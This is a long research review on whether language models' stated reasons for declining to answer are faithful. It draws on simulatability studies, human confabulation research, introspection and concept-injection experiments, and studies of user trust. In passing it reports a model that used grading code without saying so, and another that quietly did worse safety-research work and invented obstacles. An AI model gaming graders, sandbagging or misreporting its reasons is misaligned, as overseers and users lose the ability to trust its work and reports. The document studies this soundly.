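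Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when removing any one step has little effect and the reasoning as a whole does not improve accuracy. The first part of this test can miss steps that back each other up, because when one is removed, another still supports the answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved almost no school maths problems without writing out its reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a single step made a difference only about 1% of the time.

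### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Simulatability tests evaluate explanations without planting hints. An observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answer to a related question. If the explanation names the factors that led to the first answer, it should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

Earlier results were discouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were bore no relation to how well they helped people predict the model. It also notes that observers may predict correctly from their own knowledge of the world without using the explanation. Mayne and colleagues allow for this by having each observer predict twice, first with only the model's original answer and then with its explanation as well.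 Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator is the largest possible increase in accuracy. A score of 1 means the explanation made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means it did not change their accuracy, and a negative score means it made them less accurate.

Suppose a model sees two conflicting records about the bridge, chooses "unknown" from a list of answers, and gives a reason. An observer then predicts whether it will decline in 20 related prompts. In ten, the records agree but the "unknown" option remains, and the model declines every time. In the other ten, the records conflict but the option is gone, and the model always picks a year. An observer who knows only about the original refusal predicts 20 more refusals and is right ten times.

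| Stated reason | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | |
| "The records conflict" | 0 of 20 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| "You offered 'unknown' as an option" | 20 of 20 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 |

If the AI cites the conflict, the observer will expect it to answer when the records agree and refuse when they don't. A vaguer reason that led to 13 correct predictions would score 0.3.

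Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Each related question came from the same real dataset and differed from the original in at most two details, such as the patient's age. A panel of five models, some of which were among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors.

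The scores can't reach 1 if a model answers inconsistently, but inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 0.36, while a perfect predictor of the model could have scored 0.78.

Most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply. Scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. That difference may reflect a model's privileged access to its own workings.

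In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was worse than none because it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, the model swerved into the men. The average score was 0.06 on such moral dilemmas and 0.43 on diabetes cases.

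This is the best evidence that recent models' explanations carry information about their decisions. It doesn't quite show that the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can help an observer predict decisions by naming something that only correlates with the cause. For example, the explanation "I decline questions about rural bridges" might predict refusals very well even if the actual cause is how rarely the bridge appears in the training data.

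### What carries over to refusals

The models in all these experiments had to answer, so none of the rates applies directly to refusals. The clearest lesson for refusals is that when a stated reason omits a factor, the omission is weak evidence that the factor did not matter. If models can leave a professor's opinion out of an explanation, they can also leave out an "unknown" option or an instruction to be cautious. Researchers could test this with the same design by adding such an option or instruction to the prompt, keeping the cases in which an answer turns into a refusal, and checking whether the stated reason mentions the addition.

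The results on right and wrong hints suggest that if the records about the bridge really do conflict, the model may be less likely to mention that the "unknown" option also influenced it, because it already has a good reason to give. Models also had a low rate of mentioning hints about their own earlier answers, which suggests that a model might decline a question partly because it just declined a similar one, and not say so. Both are guesses, since the experiments concern choices between answers.

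METR's reassuring result applies only to refusals that depend on reasoning. A model that gets stuck on a maths problem, or compares several long documents and finds a contradiction, probably needs its chain of thought, which should then reveal much of what happened. But recognising a name needs no written reasoning. The model's activations already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names as it reads the question, so unfamiliarity is more like the simplest hints, which models often use without mentioning them.

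Explanations that cite missing information are also harder to test than explanations that cite a hint. A model would rarely mention a Stanford professor without the hint, so a mention is informative. But most epistemic refusals cite a lack of information whatever their cause, so counting these mentions would make nearly every model look faithful. Researchers would have to supply the missing information, make an irrelevant edit for comparison, and check whether the model stops citing a lack of information when something else makes it decline.

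In many refusals, the model writes "I can't give a year" before it explains why. An explanation that comes after the refusal cannot have caused it, though it may still report the cause faithfully. Experiments that alter the reasoning before an answer therefore do not apply to such explanations. If the model reasons before it declines, the chain of thought is usually the better place to look for the cause, because the final answers in Young's tests revealed much less than the chains of thought did.

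Simulatability is the easiest of these methods to adapt, because it works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order. For refusals, an observer would read the stated reason and predict which related questions the model will decline. The test would be much more reliable with questions that the model declines about half the time. If the model declines 95 out of 100, an observer who always predicts a refusal is right 95% of the time, and only two more correct predictions would give a score of 0.4.

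## Whether a model has access to its own reasons

An observer can explain a model's refusal only from its inputs and outputs. The model might have more information, because the same network that declined to answer also generates the explanation. If it can draw on its own internal states, its explanation could contain information the observer lacks. Otherwise, it can only infer why it declined from the conversation, much as the observer would.

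### Confabulation, lies and mistakes

To confabulate is to give a false account of one's own reasons without access to them and without meaning to deceive. Doctors first used the word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened and believe what they say.

Suppose the "unknown" option made a model decline to date the bridge, and the model writes that it declined because the records conflict. That sentence could be:

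- a confabulation, if the model has no information about the option's effect and gives the reason that usually goes with such a refusal
- a lie, if the model has that information and gives another reason in order to mislead the user
- a mistake, if the model has some information about the cause but gets it wrong, as a person might misread a gauge
- indifference to truth, which philosophers call bullshit, if the model would give whatever reason sounds good even when it had better information

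Showing the model better evidence can help distinguish confabulation from indifference. A model that had confabulated should change its explanation after reading test results showing that the option mattered and the conflict did not. If it keeps citing the records, ignorance of the cause no longer adequately explains its answer.

Whether a model can intend to deceive is disputed, but researchers can at least check whether it had access to the true cause. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought repeatedly returned to the grading code before it recommended a guardian for the woman who refused insulin. Its reply left the code out, and a lack of access cannot explain the omission. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so and sometimes invented obstacles. The drop in quality was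 correlated with signs of ethical doubts in the model, so the invented obstacles may not have been innocent confabulation.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known evidence of confabulation in healthy people. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

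In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

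These explanations may have been true for some students. If the cue raised the share of students who said "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of the cued students who said it would have done so anyway. When the researchers asked directly about the cues, roughly a third of the students agreed that the cues had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as the cue could have affected.

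Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes what. In one experiment that supports this, 152 people read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted almost the same effect. If people give the same explanation whether or not they had the experience, the explanation probably does not come from the experience.

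On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the obvious cause is often the real one. They go wrong when the cause is hard to notice or seems implausible.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life. The researchers' own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics soon added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used unsuitable statistics in some studies.

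*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. On its account, introspection is about the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision, and explaining a choice afterwards also takes memory and reasoning. This may defend introspection, but it does little to defend the explanations people give, because a person who asks "why did you choose that pair?" usually wants the cause.

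More favourable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, in which Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then report how they had chosen. Across five studies, the researchers compared these reports with computer models fitted to each person's choices, and concluded that the results challenge the view that people lack insight into such decisions. One would expect people to notice that they are weighing rent against location, but not that they have a habit of picking the item on the right.

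### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that works for individuals. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

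Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count included swaps they reported noticing in interviews afterwards. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some reasons could not have been the real ones, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. An explanation could therefore contain traces of the real reason even when the participant had missed the swap.

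The effect also occurs with food and drink, not just faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) swapped jams and teas after participants had chosen between them. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The main objection is that people may notice more than they say. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that many participants do detect the swap. In an experiment with 87 adolescents, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that about 10% of participants reported the swap at the time, but over half said later that they had noticed it. Some of them may have claimed this only in hindsight. Those who had noticed and explained the choice anyway were being polite or evasive, not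 confabulating.

Politeness does not fully explain why people accept false feedback about their choices, since Vogel's thesis on choice blindness found that they still accepted it when told to look for it. How people examine their choice also matters. In *A first person access* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with an expert who guided participants in describing how they had chosen, and participants detected 80% of the swaps. Close attention to a choice may make people better at reporting it, or it may only help them remember the chosen face.

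### What the comparison with people supports

The human experiments show that giving a fluent, confident and detailed reason is no evidence that someone knows the real one. This applies at least as strongly to language models, because they learned to write from text in which people explain themselves. A model trained on many sentences like "I couldn't find a reliable source" can produce another without any information about why it declined to answer.

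But the experiments on people cannot show that models lack access to their own reasons, because a brain and a language model are different systems and either could have a mechanism that the other lacks. The human results also don't provide an error rate for models.

The experiments also mostly concern preferences and judgements, while an epistemic refusal often involves a failure of memory. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people are much less ready to explain how they remembered something than why they made a choice or judgement. Someone asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to them. A model that fails to recall a fact, however, often gives a reason as readily as people explain their choices, so the human evidence on choices is more relevant than it first seems.

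### How researchers test for privileged access

A system has privileged access if it has information about its own states that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. An observer who had the model's weights and unlimited computing power could run a copy and learn anything the model could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that yields more reliable information about internal states than any process available to a third party that uses no more computation.

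They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Models could appear to report their own temperature without meeting the definition. For example, a model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, which any reader could do.

One way to test for privileged access is to see whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several tasks in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one, a model had to predict a particular word of its reply, such as the seventh, without writing the reply first. Models were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

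The team also gave GPT-5.2 difficult ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without writing any reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when it had to choose immediately, so it had some information about the outcome of its reasoning.

This is evidence of an advantage, but predicting a choice does not require knowing its cause. The model may work out what it would say by running much of the same computation that produces the reply. So it might correctly predict that it will decline to date the bridge and still be wrong about why.

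A stricter test checks whether the input alone contains the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this test to an earlier experiment in which a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Researchers had sorted the sentences into two groups by how strongly a particular pattern appeared in the model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, so it appeared to have access to its own activations.

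Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model has processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. In a related version of the task, where the groups reflected ethical content, the team shuffled the labels used to define the internal pattern, so that it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always naming the more common group, so before the shuffle it had probably been sorting the sentences by their meaning.

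Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that is closer to the refusal about conflicting records. In it, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly each answer registered inside the model, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Two models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict were right 48% to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that the names indicate how common the entities are, which affects how firmly a model holds a fact.

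A model could accurately report "this contradicts what I remember" without inspecting its memory. If a classifier succeeds, we cannot use the experiment to distinguish introspection from ordinary reading, although the classifier's success does not prove that the model relied on the same clues.

### Injected thoughts

Researchers can rule out clues in the input by leaving it unchanged and altering the model's activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, calls this concept injection:

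1. Record the model's activations when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the direction to the model's activations during some of these trials and leave the others alone.

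A trial counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then names the word correctly. The order matters because a model that had already started talking about bread, for example, could infer from its own reply that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

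The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree is an unlikely explanation. However, the model did much worse when the prompt did not mention injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept. A user who asks why a model declined likewise doesn't tell it what to look for.

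Lindsey also warns that a model may name an injected thought correctly but invent other details about it. The experiment can confirm the word the model gives, but not its description of the thought as an intrusion or a sudden vivid image. Similarly, a model that refuses to answer could be reporting a real signal of uncertainty while making up a story about searching the records.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He made Opus 4.1 begin a reply with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, it answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

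Researchers could adapt this to refusals by taking a question that a model reliably answers, inserting "I can't give a year" as its reply, and asking why it declined. If the model explains that the records conflict, it has confabulated, because it never declined. If it says the refusal wasn't its own, that would be some evidence that it can check a reply against its earlier state.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

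Detecting an injection may require less self-knowledge than it appears. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would do just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could both detect real injections, often reported an injected thought in these trials too.

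Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models still could not reliably tell the first two apart. This does not prove that they lack introspection. An obsessive prompt also changes a model's internal state, and a model might detect that state without detecting its source. But a faithful reason for a refusal often depends on knowing whether the cause was in the prompt or in the model. A model that cannot tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought may also be unable to tell whether it answered "unknown" because the prompt offered that option or because it did not know the answer.

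Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can also detect an injection without identifying it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models:

| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the concept, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%.

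The timing also suggests that detecting and naming are separate. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones later, after about 43 words in one setting. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. It seems that the model did not have the right word when it first reported an anomaly, and that continued injection gradually pushed the word into the reply.

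Suggestibility probably accounts for some of the measured detection. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, the injections also led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so suggestibility does not account for the whole effect.

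Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which a person may notice that something has happened and then supply a plausible explanation for it. If refusals work this way, a model might have a real signal that something is wrong and then attach the most common explanation. That explanation would be "there is not enough information", which is the reason models in RefusalBench most often gave by mistake.

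Information can also be present in a model long before the model can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the disturbed sentence. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

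Between early training and the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.1%, and the model's rose from 11.1% to 89.6%. The model had learned to report what was already easy to read from its activations. However, its accuracy depended heavily on the layer, and fell to 37.7% when the disturbance was in a slightly later one.

The result supports both sides of the debate. A model without any chat training can report where its activations were disturbed, not just that something is odd. But the probe could find the sentence 37.2% of the time before the model had learned anything. Such a disturbance leaves an obvious trace, and the ability to report it may not extend to subtler facts, such as which of several influences made the model decline to answer.

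Chat training seems to matter more for other kinds of report. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models reported injected concepts moderately often, with no false positives, and that post-training largely brought out this ability. The two tasks differ, so the results are compatible. They suggest that a model may need to learn each kind of self-report separately.

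### Three kinds of knowledge about ignorance

To answer "I can't give a year because the records conflict," a model has to be able to detect that it is unsure and identify what it is unsure of and why.

The best-supported claim is that a model can tell when it is unsure. Its activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names and, less clearly, between right and wrong answers. Models also tend, imperfectly, to decline questions they would get wrong. But this need not involve privileged access, since an outsider could guess that a model will struggle with a question about a county bridge from the bridge's obscurity alone. A fair test would compare the model's estimate of its own accuracy with the estimate of a classifier given only the question.

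People may judge their memories in a similar way. Singh and colleagues cite a finding that people's apparent insight into what they have memorised can come from shallow cues such as familiarity. A warning based on familiarity is still useful to the user if it predicts errors, but such a cue supports "I may get this wrong" better than it supports any claim about what is stored in memory.

A model may have the signal and still not report it. In Lederman and Mahowald's trials, even when the models answered "no" when asked whether they detected an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without one, but later layers suppressed this. Something similar can happen with uncertainty, as when Ferrando and colleagues' model leaned towards claiming to know unfamiliar names.

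Whether a model can tell what it is unsure of depends on where the uncertainty lies. If two records pasted into the prompt give different years, the model can find the disagreement by reading, without introspection. The experiments with flawed questions show that models can often do this, although they also confuse one flaw with another and report flaws in sound questions.

There is much less evidence when the gap is in the model's own knowledge. It might recognise the bridge but not know the year, or know that a bridge was rebuilt in 1891 but not whether it was this one. The experiments with injected concepts are only a rough guide, because they add something to the model's activations, whereas ignorance is usually an absence. If models often fail to name a concept that a researcher has strongly activated, there is little reason to assume that they can identify a missing fact. A closer test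 would be to remove one fact from a model, leave related facts intact, and ask the model what it no longer knows.

The evidence that a model **knows why it declined** is the weakest. A model may know that it is unsure of the year and still be wrong about what made it choose "unknown". To get this right, it would have to distinguish the effect of its uncertainty from the effects of the prompt and its training, and models have trouble distinguishing even an obsessive prompt from an injected thought.

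Researchers could test whether a model has access to its own reasons by asking it to predict how often it would decline if the records agreed, and how often if the "unknown" option were removed, then running both versions. With the invented figures for the bridge, a model with this access would predict about 78 refusals in 100 for the first and 20 for the second. If it predicted its refusals better than other models and a classifier that saw only the prompt, it would have some privileged access to what drives them. If it only did as well, it could still give users a faithful reason, but another system could have given them the same one.

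## How people respond to a reason for not knowing

Few users will check why a model declined to answer. They read "I can't give a year because the records conflict", form an opinion of the reply and decide what to do next. The stated reason can affect both the opinion and the decision, whether or not it is faithful.

### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

Satisfaction is how pleased someone is with a reply. Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goals when they can't be certain it will. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See (2004) observe in *Trust in Automation* that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, but that trust does not completely determine reliance. A driver who distrusts a navigation system may still follow it because she is lost.

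Appropriate reliance means acting on the output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured this with doctors who each diagnosed a series of 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the suggestion of a simulated AI and could switch to it. The doctor then learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. The researchers looked at the cases where the doctor and the AI had first disagreed:

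over-reliance = wrong suggestions the doctor adopted / all wrong suggestions

under-reliance = right suggestions the doctor rejected / all right suggestions

Doctors adopted 26% of the wrong suggestions when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right suggestions when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. More trust can therefore lead people to reject fewer right suggestions but adopt more wrong ones. If a study reports only that explanations raised trust, we do not know whether people made better decisions.

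These formulas need an answer that the user can accept or reject, and a refusal does not contain one. But the user can still rely on the stated reason when choosing what to do next. If the model says that the records conflict, the user may compare them. This is over-reliance if the records agree and the model declined only because the prompt offered "unknown". It is under-reliance if the model correctly says that a question is ambiguous and the user sends the same question again. A refusal may also affect how much the user relies on the model's later answers.

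### Satisfaction with explained refusals

The most direct evidence on satisfaction comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI's replies. The researchers had generated the replies in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used a typing animation to make them look live. Each question had a correct answer, a believable false answer and a refusal, and each participant saw one of the three.

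One group saw no refusals. The other four saw either two or four among the 18 replies, with or without a reason. A bare refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", with a trivial difference in wording between the two models. An explained refusal continued either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

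| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance (p = 0.11). The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), so giving a reason helped less when refusals were frequent.

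Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often. Repetition could also explain the result. Participants who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four read each reason twice, in identical words, so the reasons may have begun to look like stock phrases and lost their effect. An experiment that varied the wording could separate the two explanations.

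Even with a reason, a rare refusal scored more than a point below a false answer. People rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, so belief in the false answers does not fully explain the gap. Part of it may come from the survey question, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", because a refusal gives no answer to be satisfied with. The participants also had not chosen the questions put to the AI, and they lost nothing by believing a false answer. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together might prefer the refusal.

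The result still matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Nahar and colleagues warn that this training could reward a model for guessing. The training might not teach a model to give faithful reasons either, since people were about equally satisfied whichever of the two reasons they read.

People's dissatisfaction with individual refusals mostly did not affect their opinion of the whole system. At the end, participants rated the AI on 13 qualities, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was, and the five groups gave similar ratings. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so they may be somewhat easier to mislead with a wrong answer.

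Participants rated the answers of the systems that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of the system that always answered. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users do not automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement. But exactly half of the answers were false in every group, so the refusing systems showed no better judgement for participants to notice. A fairer test would have the four refusals replace only false answers, which would make 9 of the remaining 14 answers correct, or 64% instead of 50%.

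The stated reasons were unfaithful because they had nothing to do with why the AI declined. The researchers had a verified answer to every question and rotated the refusals across the questions, so one participant read a refusal where another read an answer. The AI's claim to have looked for information was also false, because it had not searched for anything. A plausible sentence was enough to raise satisfaction, even though the reason it gave was unfaithful.

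Two earlier studies had similar findings. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials without a justification more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than more informative ones. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred refusals with an explanation to direct refusals, but preferred full compliance to both. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) classifies both studies as research on safety refusals, which people may resent for different reasons than they resent an AI saying it does not know.

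### Whether the content of a reason matters

Since the two scripted reasons worked equally well, one might suspect that any reason would do. The classic evidence for this idea is Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. In the best known of their three field experiments, an experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which only repeats what anyone at a photocopier wants. These are the shares who agreed:

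| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues argued that people often respond to the familiar form of a request without attending to its meaning, unless granting it takes some effort. An equivalent refusal would be "I can't answer that because I'm unable to provide an answer".

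The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. In the striking result for small requests, 14 of 15 people agreed in one group and 9 of 15 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts more than 1,500 citations of the study, including uncritical ones in recent applied research, and asks whether anyone has replicated it.

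The post cites a partial replication by Folkes (1985), who ran similar experiments at copying machines and did not find the original pattern. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". So people do seem to pay attention to what a reason means, even when a stranger asks for a small favour.

Empty reasons worked only for small favours, and the scripted reasons worked only for rare refusals. In both cases, a weak reason may be good enough until the inconvenience to the listener grows. But unlike the empty reasons, both scripted reasons tell the user something about why there is no answer, and both are believable for a question about health or law. People may have read them carefully and found them equally acceptable.

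Researchers could test whether a reason's content matters by adding an empty reason and an implausible one, such as "I found conflicting information" in reply to a question about the capital of France. If those also raised satisfaction to about 1.9, the increase would come from giving a reason at all, whatever its content.

### Trust after an explanation

A reason can also change how much people trust a system that has made mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed university students slides of terrain and asked them to decide, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when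 the trust was unwarranted.

This is older research on a simple device, and the explanation covered errors in general, whereas a stated reason for not knowing covers one refusal. But it shows that explaining a weakness can make a system seem more dependable. Unexplained errors make people doubt everything else the system does, and being able to explain an error may let them see it as an exception.

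When a model declines to date a bridge "because the records conflict", the phrase suggests that the model checked the records and would have given a date if they had agreed. A user who believes this may trust the model's next date more, even though the model may not have checked any records.

The results on scripted refusals cast some doubt on this, because participants gave the AI similar overall ratings, including for trustworthiness, whether or not it explained its refusals. However, the students had watched the aid fail, whereas these participants did not find out during the session which answers were false, so they had no confirmed errors for a reason to excuse.

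### Reliance on later advice

Wolczynski and colleagues measured what people did after an AI declined to advise them. In their experiment, 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to sign up for. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never found out whether their choices were right.

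The researchers told a control group that the AI would advise on every decision, and it did. They told the others that it would give recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you" and that any advice it gave was high-confidence. In fact, the AI withheld advice on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random from the third through the sixth, and participants saw only the words "No advice available."

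For the last two decisions, everyone received advice again. The AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it:

| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (the top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts accepted more advice from the AI that had sometimes declined, and everyone else accepted slightly less. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, but the drop among non-experts alone is not. Only 115 participants counted as experts, so the size of their increase is also uncertain.

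The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. When the researchers grouped participants by how many of their early choices had been right, the pattern disappeared.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing advice against one's own judgement is tiring, and that confident people welcome a break from it. Experts whose AI had sometimes declined did report less mental effort than other experts, at 2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. Non-experts averaged 2.81 whether or not their AI had declined. But the researchers estimate that lower effort increased experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

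The AI's silence seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept its advice. Among experts whose first choice was wrong, those in the control group accepted advice 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later. In the group whose AI sometimes stayed silent, acceptance was 60.6% before the first silence and 67.2% afterwards.

It is hard to tell how much the stated policy contributed, because no group was given only the policy or only the silences. The two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence, which suggests that the policy alone had little effect. However, the policy might matter only once there is a silence for it to explain. Without an explanation, "No advice available" could look like a fault, but someone who has read that the AI speaks only when it has something valuable to add could see it as restraint.

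In the control group, the AI also recommended something other than the participant's choice more often, about three times in the first six decisions compared with about once in the other group. The researchers checked whether this explained the experts' declining interest and found no sign that it did.

As with the scripted refusals, the stated reason was unrelated to the actual cause. Participants believed the AI withheld advice because it would add little, but the advice was withheld at random and would have been sound. If the stated policy contributed to the effect, it did so despite being neither faithful nor even accurate.

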